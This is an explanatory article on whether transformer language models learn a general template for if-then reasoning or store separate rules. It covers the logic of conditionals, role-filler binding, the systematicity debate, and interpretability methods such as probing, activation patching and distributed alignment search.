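# Do language models trained on if-then sentences learn a general template for conditional reasoning?

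## If-then sentences and how a language model processes them

A conditional is a sentence of the form "if p, then q", such as "If the lamp is red, the door is locked". The "if" part (p) is the antecedent and the "then" part (q) is the consequent. Their order doesn't matter, so "The door is locked if the lamp is red" has the same antecedent and consequent. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that contains conditionals on a wide range of subjects. From these examples, a model might learn a general way of applying conditionals or just a very large number of particular conditionals.

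### Four inferences from one conditional

Suppose the sentence about the lamp is true. Four short arguments start from it, each adding one more premise.

| Inference | Added premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The lamp is red. | The door is locked. | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The door is not locked. | The lamp is not red. | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | The door is locked. | The lamp is red. | No |
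| Denying the antecedent | The lamp is not red. | The door is not locked. | No |

One situation is a counterexample to both invalid arguments. Suppose the lamp is green and a guard has locked the door for the night. The conditional is still true, the door is locked, and the lamp is not red.

*Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) defines a logically valid inference as one whose conclusion is true whenever its premises are, however one understands its non-logical words. These are words like "lamp" and "door", as opposed to logical words like "if" and "not". Modus tollens is therefore valid even when the non-logical words are nonsense. From one of the paper's examples, "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled", and the premise that the flugel was not zargled, it follows that the flugel was not blimmed.

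In the simplest theory of "if", the truth of "if p, then q" depends only on whether p and q are true. Logicians call this reading of "if" the material conditional.

| p: the lamp is red | q: the door is locked | If p, then q |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

There are sixteen ways to fill in the last column, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) explains why this one is the only serious candidate. When p is true and q is false, the conditional must be false, because otherwise modus ponens could lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The other three rows come from an example. "If it's a square, it has four sides" is true of a hidden figure whether the figure is a square (p and q both true), some other rectangle (p false, q true) or a triangle (both false). If a conditional's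 truth depends only on the truth of its parts, every other conditional with one of these three combinations must be true as well.

The table also shows which of the four inferences are valid. The conditional is true in three rows. In the only one of these where p is true, q is also true, so modus ponens is valid. In the only one where q is false, p is also false, so modus tollens is valid. The other two inferences are invalid because p can be either true or false when q is true, and q can be either true or false when p is false.

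Ordinary "if" often conveys more than the table captures. On the material reading, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock" is true even if the wire is dead, as long as nobody touches it. Holliday and colleagues report that almost all philosophers, linguists and logicians consider that reading a very poor approximation of ordinary "if". Listeners may also hear "only if" in a conditional, or take it as a claim about causes or evidence, but the verdicts on the four inferences above are not in dispute.

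### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the common version of the transformer as the standard design of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, though OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its later GPT models.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares this prediction with the token that really came next in the text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the error would be smaller in the same context. The predictions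 are no better than chance at first and improve over a vast number of these adjustments. No programmer writes a rule for "if", so whatever a model does with conditionals is a product of this training.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its parameters and a particular prompt, so they vary between prompts.

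The computation begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers, with some information about the token's position. At this stage the vector for "red" has nothing in it about lamps. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, follow a common practice in calling this running vector the residual stream. There is one at every token position, and at each layer it changes by addition:

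new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, after the attention heads have added their part. Only the heads carry information between positions. The output of one head at position i is

sum over all j ≤ i of a(i, j) · x(j) · W

where x(j) is the residual-stream vector at position j, a(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W is a matrix of parameters belonging to that head. For each i, the shares add up to one. They depend on how well a "query" computed from position i matches a "key" computed from position j, so they change with the text, while W fixes what kind of information the head copies once it has found a match. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in all, and training can shape each of them to follow a different kind of link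 between words.

The condition j ≤ i means that a head can read only from the current and earlier positions. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

A language model can have a conditional in context, meaning that it appears in the prompt, or in weights, meaning that training has stored it in the parameters. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) treats these as two fundamentally different kinds of information. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives an example of the second kind, in which a model learns the rule "IF NAME=Bob → JOB=Builder" in training and is then tested with the prompt "This person is named Bob and works as a". The prompt contains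 no "if" and doesn't mention builders, so the rule has to come from the parameters.

### One prompt, followed through the model

This invented prompt includes the conditional in its context: "If the lamp is red, the door is locked. The lamp is red. So the door is". If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the prompt has twenty tokens, and the model predicts the next one from the vector at the final "is". At first, that vector encodes only the word "is" and its position.

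To predict "locked" using the conditional, the layers must add a good deal of information to the vector at the final position, including that the sentence is about the door. Some component must find the conditional with a door in its consequent, and some component must match the second "red" with the first, because the conditional supports a conclusion about the door only if the lamp is red. Then information about "locked", ten tokens back, must reach the final position in a form that the unembedding will turn into a high score for that word.

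Attention heads cannot read later words, so no vector in the first sentence can contain information about "The lamp is red", which comes afterward. The model can therefore match this statement to the condition only at the second "red" or later. Studies of similar prompts divide the process into different steps. *A Implies B* (2024) reports separate groups of heads that locate the rule, move it, process the facts and determine the answer, while *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) distinguishes testing the condition from routing the answer to the output.

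A model can also predict "locked" without using the conditional. Doors are often locked in ordinary text, so an association in the parameters already gives the word some probability. The model can also copy the answer from the prompt, where "the door is" has already appeared once, followed by "locked". Attention heads called induction heads do this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current words and copying what followed. But the same kind of search can sometimes be fairly described as applying a rule. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025), where rules have the form "A>X", it finds the rule that begins with A and retrieves X.

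Changing the second sentence to "The lamp is green" helps distinguish these possibilities. A model that only copies would still predict "locked". The conditional now supports neither "locked" nor "unlocked" (concluding "unlocked" would be denying the antecedent), but the model must still assign probabilities to possible next tokens. If its prediction depends on the condition, the probability of "locked" should fall.

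### Reading and replacing activations

The output alone gives limited information about how the model reached it, so researchers also examine the activations. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property from the activations. For the lamp prompt, the property could be whether the antecedent holds. The researcher writes a few hundred variants, some with a fact that matches the condition and some without, runs the model on each, and saves the vector at the final "is" from one layer. The probe learns to predict the label from the vector. If it then correctly sorts variants it has never seen, the vector contains information that separates the two cases. If every conditional says "red", the probe may only detect which colour word is in the second sentence, so a good set also includes "If the lamp is green". Even then, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*,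 a probe shows a correlation, which doesn't establish whether the model uses the information.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a piece of information by changing its activations partway through the computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, here the red-lamp and green-lamp versions, runs the model on the red version, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the green version but replaces the vector at one place, say the residual stream at the final "is" after the tenth layer, with the one saved from the red run. If the probability of "locked" returns to its red-lamp level, that vector was enough to restore the answer. Repeating this for other layers and positions shows where the difference between red and green matters.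 Patching from green into red tests whether the model needs the original activation to produce the answer.

A positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Both versions contain a conditional about a door, so the method misses any component that responds to conditionals or to doors in the same way in both runs. Late in the network, the transplanted vector may contain only the word "locked" and no longer the fact about the lamp. The method also works for rules stored in the weights. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* replaces "Bob" with "Alice", copies the attention output at the final token from the Bob run into the Alice run, one layer at a time, and checks whether this restores "Builder".

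With enough work, these tools could give a fairly complete account of how a model gets from the red lamp to the locked door, but that account would cover only one conditional. The same model can also take prompts about wedding guests or the flugel, or a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". It may process all of these through the same internal steps, with only the content changing. Or it may use separate associations for each, so many that they look like a general skill from the outside.

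## A general template and a collection of separate rules

A model cannot infer that dropping a glass usually breaks it just from skill with the word "if". It has to store such facts one by one, whether it learns them from conditionals or from stories about broken glasses. But it could use a shared routine to reason from different conditionals, whether they are in the prompt or stored in its parameters.

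A template is one internal routine that applies conditionals whatever their words or subject. For modus ponens, the routine would do this:

apply("if p, then q", p) = q, for every p and q

A general template uses the same parameters to apply "if p then q" for every choice of p and q. Separate rules are stored associations, each linking one antecedent to its consequent, with no shared routine for applying them. For example, a model might store one association from a dropped glass to a broken one and another from rain to wet streets, and training could erase either without affecting the other.

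The two hypotheses differ in how much a model has to learn. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 conditionals and can use each in four ways: to predict q from p, to rule out p when q is false, to answer "What happens if p?", and to detect that a story contradicts the conditional. This takes 1,000 stored facts and four routines if the model has one shared routine for each use, but 4,000 associations if it has separate rules. With separate rules, learning to predict q from p for a new conditional also doesn't help with the other three uses.

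### What would count as a template

A template has four properties. One is that it works for any filler. A role is a place in a structure, such as "antecedent", and a filler is the content that occupies it, such as "the lamp is red". A routine that works for sentences about lamps but not for sentences about made-up things like flugels is at best a template for part of the language.

A template for conditionals also has to respond to the logical words. Four sentences with the same p and q support different conclusions (here "or" allows both to be true):

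| Sentence | Given that p is true | Given that q is true |
|---|---|---|
| If p, q | q follows | Nothing follows about p |
| q if p | q follows | Nothing follows about p |
| q only if p | Nothing follows about q | p follows |
| p or q | Nothing follows about q | Nothing follows about p |

A model that has learned a general template should draw the same inferences from "If p, q" and "q if p", but it should treat "q only if p" as "If q, p". A model that treats all three sentences alike has learned that p and q are related but not which one implies the other.

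The other two marks concern the inside of the network. First, the routine has to produce the answer, not just be detectable by a probe. Second, the model has to reuse the routine across tasks, such as completing a sentence, answering a yes-or-no question or following an instruction that begins with "if". A model with a different routine for each task has several narrow templates, even if each one works with any words.

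### A toy example

A vocabulary of 100 words gives 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of different words for prompts such as "If fish then chair. Fish:", where the right continuation is "chair". If training includes 3,000 of these pairs, a learner that stores them in a table can answer about 30% of the possible prompts and can only guess at the rest. A learner that finds the antecedent, compares it with the query and returns the consequent can answer all 9,900.

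A test on the 6,900 unseen pairs therefore distinguishes the table from the routine. But a simple copier that outputs whatever word follows "then" also passes, without using the antecedent. A slightly better copier finds an earlier occurrence of the query word, skips one word and outputs the next, but both copiers fail on harder prompts.

| Prompt | Table | Simple copier | Better copier | Routine |
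|---|---|---|---|---|
| If fish then chair. Fish: (unseen pair) | Guesses | Right | Right | Right |
| If fish then chair. If spoon then river. Spoon: | Guesses | Right half the time | Right | Right |
| Chair if fish. Fish: | Guesses | Has no "then" to use | Wrong | Right |
| Fish or chair. Fish: | Guesses | Has no "then" to use | Wrong | Right (favours no word) |

With two conditionals in the prompt, the simple copier finds two words that follow "then" and has no way to choose between them. If the query is equally likely to use either conditional, the simple copier is right half the time. The better copier passes this test, but it outputs "chair" for "Fish or chair", where nothing can be concluded about the chair.

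Success on new pairs is therefore evidence against a table, but it is not enough to establish a template. Success on longer prompts is stronger evidence against a table. There are 100 × 99 × 98 × 97, or about 94 million, ways to fill two conditionals with four different words, and each allows two queries. No learner could see more than a small fraction of these prompts in training, so one that does well on them must have learned something more general than a table, though it might still be the better copier rather than a template.

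### Keeping roles and fillers apart

To apply any conditional, a network has to keep track of which clause is the antecedent. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why this is harder with vectors than with written symbols. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector for each word, "If P, then Q" and "If Q, then P" would have the same sum.

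One solution is a separate vector for every combination, such as "lamp-as-antecedent" and "lamp-as-consequent". For 100 words and two roles, this takes 200 vectors, and what the network learns about one of them doesn't carry over to the others. Another solution is one vector for each word and one for each role, 102 in all, with a fixed operation that combines them. McCoy and colleagues use the tensor product (⊗), which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. A conditional about a lamp and a door then becomes

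W · (lamp ⊗ antecedent + door ⊗ consequent) + b

where W and b turn the resulting grid of numbers into a vector of the right size. This scheme has role-filler independence: the vector for a role is the same whatever fills it, and the vector for a filler is the same in every role.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), described another problem with having a separate feature for every combination of item and role. Their example is about who loves and hates whom, but it applies to conditionals too. Suppose a prompt links the lamp to the door and the bell to the gate. Its features are lamp-as-antecedent, door-as-consequent, bell-as-antecedent and gate-as-consequent. A prompt that links the lamp to the gate and the bell to the door has the same four, so these features can't distinguish the two prompts. The network could add features for whole conditionals,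 but it would then need about as many features as there are sentences. With separate role vectors, it needs only a few more roles, such as "antecedent of the second conditional".

McCoy and colleagues looked for role-filler structure in GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public parameters, while it worked on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. They fitted filler and role vectors to the model's activations, leaving out some filler-role combinations. If the model stored each combination separately, the fitted vectors would not help predict the missing ones. The best strategy for n missing combinations would then be to assign n words to n places at random, which succeeds once in n! attempts (one in six for three words). For larger numbers of missing combinations, the fitted vectors did much better than random assignment on every task except arithmetic.

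The researchers also edited the activations. To make the model respond to "The spy helped the clever poet" as if it had read "The clever spy helped the poet", they subtracted the vector for "clever" as a description of the object and added the one for "clever" as a description of the subject. Across 31 kinds of edit on the six tasks, the model gave the intended response about 90% of the time.

This is good evidence that a language model can keep roles and fillers apart, though none of the six tasks used conditionals. The closest task was syllogisms, with premises such as "All gamblers are painters", and the unedited model solved only 76% of them. The study also doesn't establish how later layers use the structure, so it is stronger evidence for the representation a template needs than for the routine itself. McCoy and colleagues raise the possibility that networks develop this structure only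 for combinations in their training data. That could explain why networks often fail when a familiar word appears in a new position.

### Does systematic thought need variables?

A variable, such as p or q in "if p, then q", is a placeholder for anything of the right kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the mind must work on structured symbols, and so cannot be just a network of simple connected units. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, made a related case for operations over variables. Together they give a four-step argument, and supporters of graded, content-sensitive learning have a reply to each step.

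**Human abilities come in related groups.** People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity and extend it to inference. They claim that anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". By the same reasoning, anyone who can apply conditionals about lamps should also be able to apply conditionals about bells.

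Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, reply that natural language is much less uniform than this. They describe it as a network of constructions, which are learned pairings of form and function with slots that some fillers suit better than others. For example, "X is the new Y" works in "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", but "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense. "If it snows, it snows" is a tautology, yet listeners understand it to mean something that depends on the context.

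Both sides accept some exceptions. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat idioms such as "kick the bucket" as exceptions, and Marcus cites an experiment in which people who adjusted their pointing at a few locations adjusted much less at distant ones. How people reason with everyday conditionals also depends on the content. But Weissweiler and colleagues agree that rules are crucial in logic, mathematics and programming, so their examples are weaker evidence about modus ponens than about ordinary phrases.

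Memorised examples cannot explain these families. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare memorisation to learning a language from a phrase book, where someone could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Marcus likewise denies that looking up an entry in a table counts as applying a rule.

This is a fair objection to a table of independent entries, but a network can share what it learns between examples without having explicit rules. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a network that produced both regular forms (walk, walked) and irregular ones (go, went) through a single set of connections, with no explicit rule for adding "-ed". According to McClelland and Patterson, a symbolic rule for regular verbs should appear suddenly and ignore a verb's sound and meaning,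 while a network should learn gradually and be sensitive to both. The observations they report fit the network account on all three points. The wider dispute over the past tense lasted for decades, and Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had "won".

**The explanation must be that representations have structure and that operations act on their form.** "P and Q" contains P as a part, so a single operation that detaches a part can handle every inference from "P and Q" to P. Marcus looks for similar operations in functions such as f(x) = x, where every new input needs a new output, so remembering old outputs doesn't help. In one of his experiments, seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to syllables in an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga". They then attended longer to "wo fe fe", which broke the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which followed it, although all the syllables were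 new.

A process can look like rule application without following rules exactly. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) treats rule application as a higher-level description of a network satisfying many soft numerical constraints at once. McCoy and colleagues defend limitivism, the related view that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them. They trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activations at the final period. It was right 71% of the time with the model's own activations and 96% with idealised role-filler versions of them. They conclude that the structure is real but noisy. A model with a template of this kind could apply it to any conditional and still make mistakes that a computer program would not.

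**Ordinary training does not give a network variables.** Marcus trained a small network to copy strings of four binary digits, all ending in 0. People shown such examples expect 1111 to give 1111, but the network usually gave 1110, because training adjusts the connections to each output separately and the last output had never been 1. Marcus accepts that networks can represent rules, but he argues that a network that does so implements operations over variables rather than doing without them.

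Transformers have a similar problem. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on problems made of facts and rules such as "If A then B", with 100 symbols kept out of training. The standard model failed when even one of the unseen symbols appeared, because it had learned never to output them. Adding an attention mechanism that copies input symbols solved this for one unseen symbol, given enough variety in training, but not when every symbol was new. The vectors for the unseen symbols had become almost identical during training, so the model could hardly tell them apart. With all the symbol vectors frozen at their random starting values, the models could solve problems made entirely of unseen symbols.

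A network that has a general routine can therefore still fail on new symbols, because it may be unable to tell them apart or output them. Nonsense words such as "flugel" are an easier test for a language model, because it can usually build them from tokens it has seen in training.

Architecture also affects how much training a network needs. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, taught networks abstract rules about images, such as whether two are the same, and tested them on images withheld from training. A transformer generalised well on some tasks, but not when it was trained on only a handful of the 100 images. A network with a memory designed to bind variables to their values scored at least 95% on all four tasks, even when trained on that few images.

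Transformers can learn part of a rule they were never directly shown, so they are not limited to interpolating between similar training examples. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on a row of cells that change step by step under the XOR rule, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Changing either input reverses the output, so interpolating from the cases most similar to a missing one gives the wrong answer. Gray withheld one entry of the rule's truth table from direct training, leaving only its indirect effects on later steps. The transformer still recovered the missing entry, and an analysis of its circuit confirmed that it computed XOR exactly. The experiment did not test whether ordinary language training produces such a rule for conditionals.

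### Partial templates

Many possibilities lie between one universal routine and a collection of separate rules. A model might have one routine for physical causes ("If you drop the glass, it breaks") and another for permissions ("If you have a ticket, you may enter"). It might handle "if p, then q" but not "q if p", or modus ponens but not modus tollens. It might also use the same mechanism to find the relevant conditional in every case, but different mechanisms to produce the answer.

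A routine can also accept any content but work better with some content than others. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues took a similar view of schemata, which are mental outlines of familiar situations with places for the details. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), they redescribed schemata in terms of units and activations to make them more flexible and more sensitive to context. Constructions can also be more or less sensitive to content. Weissweiler and colleagues treat a rule-like construction as a limiting case, so a full template would be a construction whose slots accept anything.

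A model can also have both a template and separate rules. For example, it might have a general routine for conditionals in the prompt and a strong association between doors and "locked". When the two conflict, the association may determine the output even though the routine is intact.

In the toy vocabulary, a partial template could be mistaken for a weak general one. If the 100 words are 50 animals and 50 tools, a learner might have one routine for conditionals about animals and another for those about tools, but none for mixed pairs. It would handle 2 × 50 × 49 = 4,900 of the 9,900 pairs, or 49%. A single routine that covers all pairs but often makes mistakes could have the same average score. But the learner with two routines would get every unmixed pair right and fail on the mixed ones, while the single routine would be right about half the time on both kinds.

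## Tests that could reveal a template, and how they can mislead

Researchers can test for a template by checking whether a model handles new fillers, whether its activations contain the information a template needs, whether changing that information changes the answer, and whether the same change works with other words and formats. Each test gives stronger evidence than the one before, but a model without a template can pass any of them.

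### New fillers

In the simplest test, researchers leave some fillers out of training and then test the network on them. A network with a template should do about as well on these as on familiar ones. A network with separate rules has no rule for the new fillers, so it should guess.

The result can depend on how many fillers the researchers withhold. Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020), in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, varied this number in a visual puzzle. The first row of the puzzle has three different shapes, and the second row has the same three in some order, with the last one missing. If the first row is a circle, a square and a star, and the second begins with a star and a circle, the answer is a square. The researchers withheld 0, 50, 85, 95 or 97 of 100 shapes from training. Withholding 97 reduced the number of possible training puzzles from about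 5.8 million to 36. Whenever they withheld any shapes, they tested the networks on puzzles made entirely of those shapes.

When no shapes were withheld from training, the test puzzles were new arrangements of familiar shapes. A standard recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, solved nearly all of them when each shape was represented by a simple code instead of an image. Its accuracy fell as more shapes were withheld, reaching chance at 95. A network with a memory that stores roles and fillers separately stayed close to 100%, even after training on only three shapes. Testing only new arrangements of familiar shapes would not have revealed this difference between the two networks.

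This design can also make a network look worse than it is. In one version, the networks had to draw the missing image, and no part of them had been trained on the withheld images. Even the network with the separate memory failed, presumably because its drawing component had never learned to produce these images. When it only had to choose among four options, it was nearly perfect again. Lazić and colleagues' transformers had a similar problem with symbols they had never learned to output.

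A language model can pass this test without a template by copying the consequent, as the copiers in the toy vocabulary did. It can also treat a new filler like a familiar one. If "lamp" appears in the training conditionals but "lantern" doesn't, their vectors may be so similar that a rule about lamps also covers lanterns. Sinha and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier study with randomly generated fillers, some of which may have been close to fillers from training. It is also hard to be sure that a conditional is new to a model trained on much of the internet. Invented words make it easier to be sure, but the model can still copy them.

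### Probes and control tasks

To use a template, a model must represent certain information, such as which clause is the antecedent and whether the antecedent holds. A researcher can look for this information by training a probe on the model's activations for conditionals about some subjects and testing it on conditionals about others. If the model has a template, a probe trained on lamps and doors should also work for bells and gates, because the model represents an antecedent in the same way whatever it is about. If the model has separate rules, each rule can have its own pattern of activations, and the probe should fail on subjects it wasn't trained on.

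The probe can mislead because it is a trained classifier and may learn the answer on its own. If "lamp" is always in the antecedent in the probe's data and "door" is always in the consequent, the probe can score 100% by memorising which words belong to which role, even if the model doesn't represent roles.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe as a way to control for a probe's capacity to memorise. In a control task, the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, for example by tossing a coin, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

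selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control task may have memorised nearly everything. If it scored only 60% on the control task, its 97% on the real task would be much stronger evidence about the model.

High selectivity still doesn't show that the probe has found the right property. If every conditional in the data begins with "if", the probe can find the antecedent from its position, so the data should also contain sentences like "The door is locked if the lamp is red". Probe results also don't show that the model uses the information. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a case in which a model's activations contained the moral framing of a question in an easily readable form, but this had no measurable effect on the model's verdict. A model could likewise represent "the antecedent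 holds" without using it, and get its answer by copying.

### Interchange interventions

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it. An interchange intervention is activation patching with a prediction made in advance. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the model might follow. For rules with an "otherwise", it could be:

match = true if the stated fact is the antecedent, false if not  
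answer = the consequent if match is true, the alternative if not

The researcher then needs two prompts, called the base and the source:

- **Base:** "If the lamp is red, the door is locked, otherwise it is open. The lamp is green. So the door is"
- **Source:** "If the bell is loud, the cat is awake, otherwise it is asleep. The bell is loud. So the cat is"

In the base prompt, match is false and the answer is "open". In the source prompt, match is true and the answer is "awake". If the algorithm runs on the base prompt but uses the value of match from the source, it outputs "locked", which is not the answer to either prompt. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the model by copying part of its activations from the source run into the base run.

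| Model's answer after the swap | What the copied part probably contained |
|---|---|
| "locked" | Information that the condition is met |
| "awake" | The source's answer |
| "open" (no change) | Nothing that the model uses at this point |

This test is informative because the two prompts have unrelated subjects. If the model has a template, "the condition is met" should mean the same thing in a prompt about a bell as in one about a lamp. If it has separate rules, the activations from the source prompt belong to the rule about the bell and the cat, and they shouldn't help the model choose between "locked" and "open".

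The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs where the model's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), if the score is perfect for every variable in the algorithm, every possible intervention has the same effect on the model as on the algorithm. Even then, the algorithm may not be the only one that fits, since Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that many different algorithms can align with the same network.

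### Distributed alignment search

The researcher also has to decide which part of the activations to copy. Individual neurons are an obvious choice, but they can fail even when the network follows the algorithm exactly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false:

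h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q  
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q  
output "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The network gives the right output for all four inputs. Take a base input where p is false and q is true, which gives h = (−0.34, 0.94), and a source input where both are true, which gives h = (0.60, 1.28). Changing p to true in the base should change the output to "true". But copying h₁ from the source into the base makes the sum h₁ + h₂ = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false". The copy fails because (h₁, h₂) is (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, so neither neuron represents p alone. If the researcher undoes the rotation, replaces the base's first number with the source's, and rotates back, h becomes (0.60, 1.28). The sum is then 1.88, and the output is "true".

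In a language model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it from examples:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the model and a number of dimensions k.
2. For many pairs of base and source prompts, the algorithm gives the correct answer y\* after its variable has taken the source's value.
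3. The model runs on both prompts, which gives the vectors h_b and h_s at the chosen place. The researcher replaces k dimensions of h_b with those of h_s and lets the base run continue.
4. Training adjusts the choice of dimensions so that y\* becomes more likely. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

In step 3, the new vector is

h′ = h_b + P Pᵀ (h_s − h_b)

where P is a matrix with k columns, all of length one and at right angles to each other. Multiplying by P Pᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in these k dimensions, so everything else in h_b stays the same. Training minimises

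loss(P) = − Σ log p(y\* | base prompt, with h′ in place of h_b)

summed over the pairs. The accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model's most likely answer is y\*, and the researcher should compute it on pairs that played no part in training. The value of k normally comes from trial and error, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version of DAS that learns it as well.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true", while (A, B, C, C) is "false". The natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are equal and then compares the two results. DAS found both intermediate results in the first layer with 100% accuracy, while the best search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60%.

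Their other experiment shows how a search for a template can mislead. They trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". Their algorithm had a variable for whether one word implies the other, and DAS found this variable with 100% accuracy too. But when the researchers tried to divide it into smaller parts, it split almost perfectly into the identity of one word and the identity of the other. The model had stored the two words and still had to compare them to determine whether one implied the other. In the first network, the same attempt to split "these two objects are equal" did no better than chance, so that variable did represent the relation.

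A variable for "the condition is met" could likewise be split into two parts, the word "red" from the conditional and the word "red" from the fact. Copying both from the source would give the right answer even if the model compared them using a separate rule for each word. A researcher who claims to have found a template should therefore try to split its variables. This study also measured accuracy on the pairs used to train the rotation, so its figures are weaker evidence than the same figures on new pairs would be.

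### Directions that create their own effect

DAS looks for whatever part of the activations gives the desired answer, and it can find a part that the model doesn't normally use for that purpose. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a network that simply returns its input x:

h = (x, 0, x)  
output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first changes with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, copying only the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the base vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied the third unit, so the direction does equally well by this measure. But copying it changes the output only because it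 uses the difference in the first unit to change the second.

The researchers then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used prompts like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Anna". The model finds the answer partly by tracking which name comes first. They used DAS to look for this information in the residual stream, where they expected to find it, and in a feed-forward network that earlier work had not given a significant role. In the table below, a reduction of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average, which was the aim of the swap.

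| What they replaced | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the feed-forward activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

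Makelov and colleagues found that replacing the activation along one direction in the feed-forward network had a large effect on the output, although replacing the whole activation had almost none. Most of this effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same step. They concluded that the first direction was an illusion and the second was real.

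Several of the people who developed DAS disagreed. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that the check can also reject a correct direction. In the toy network, the third unit is obviously the right one, but after removing the part of its direction that can't influence the output, the swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argue that changing 4.2% of the answers is a failure, given that the model solves about 92% of the original prompts, so nobody following the usual standard would have claimed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply to the last point that models often use several components for one job, so a component that moves the preference halfway matters, because three of them together would change the answer.

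Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in their toy network are somewhat artificial, since a different choice of coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about the network that are worth discovering. They may be right, but finding such a direction doesn't help much in deciding whether a model has learned a template, because a template has to produce the model's ordinary answers, and a pathway can't do that if it is inactive until a researcher activates it.

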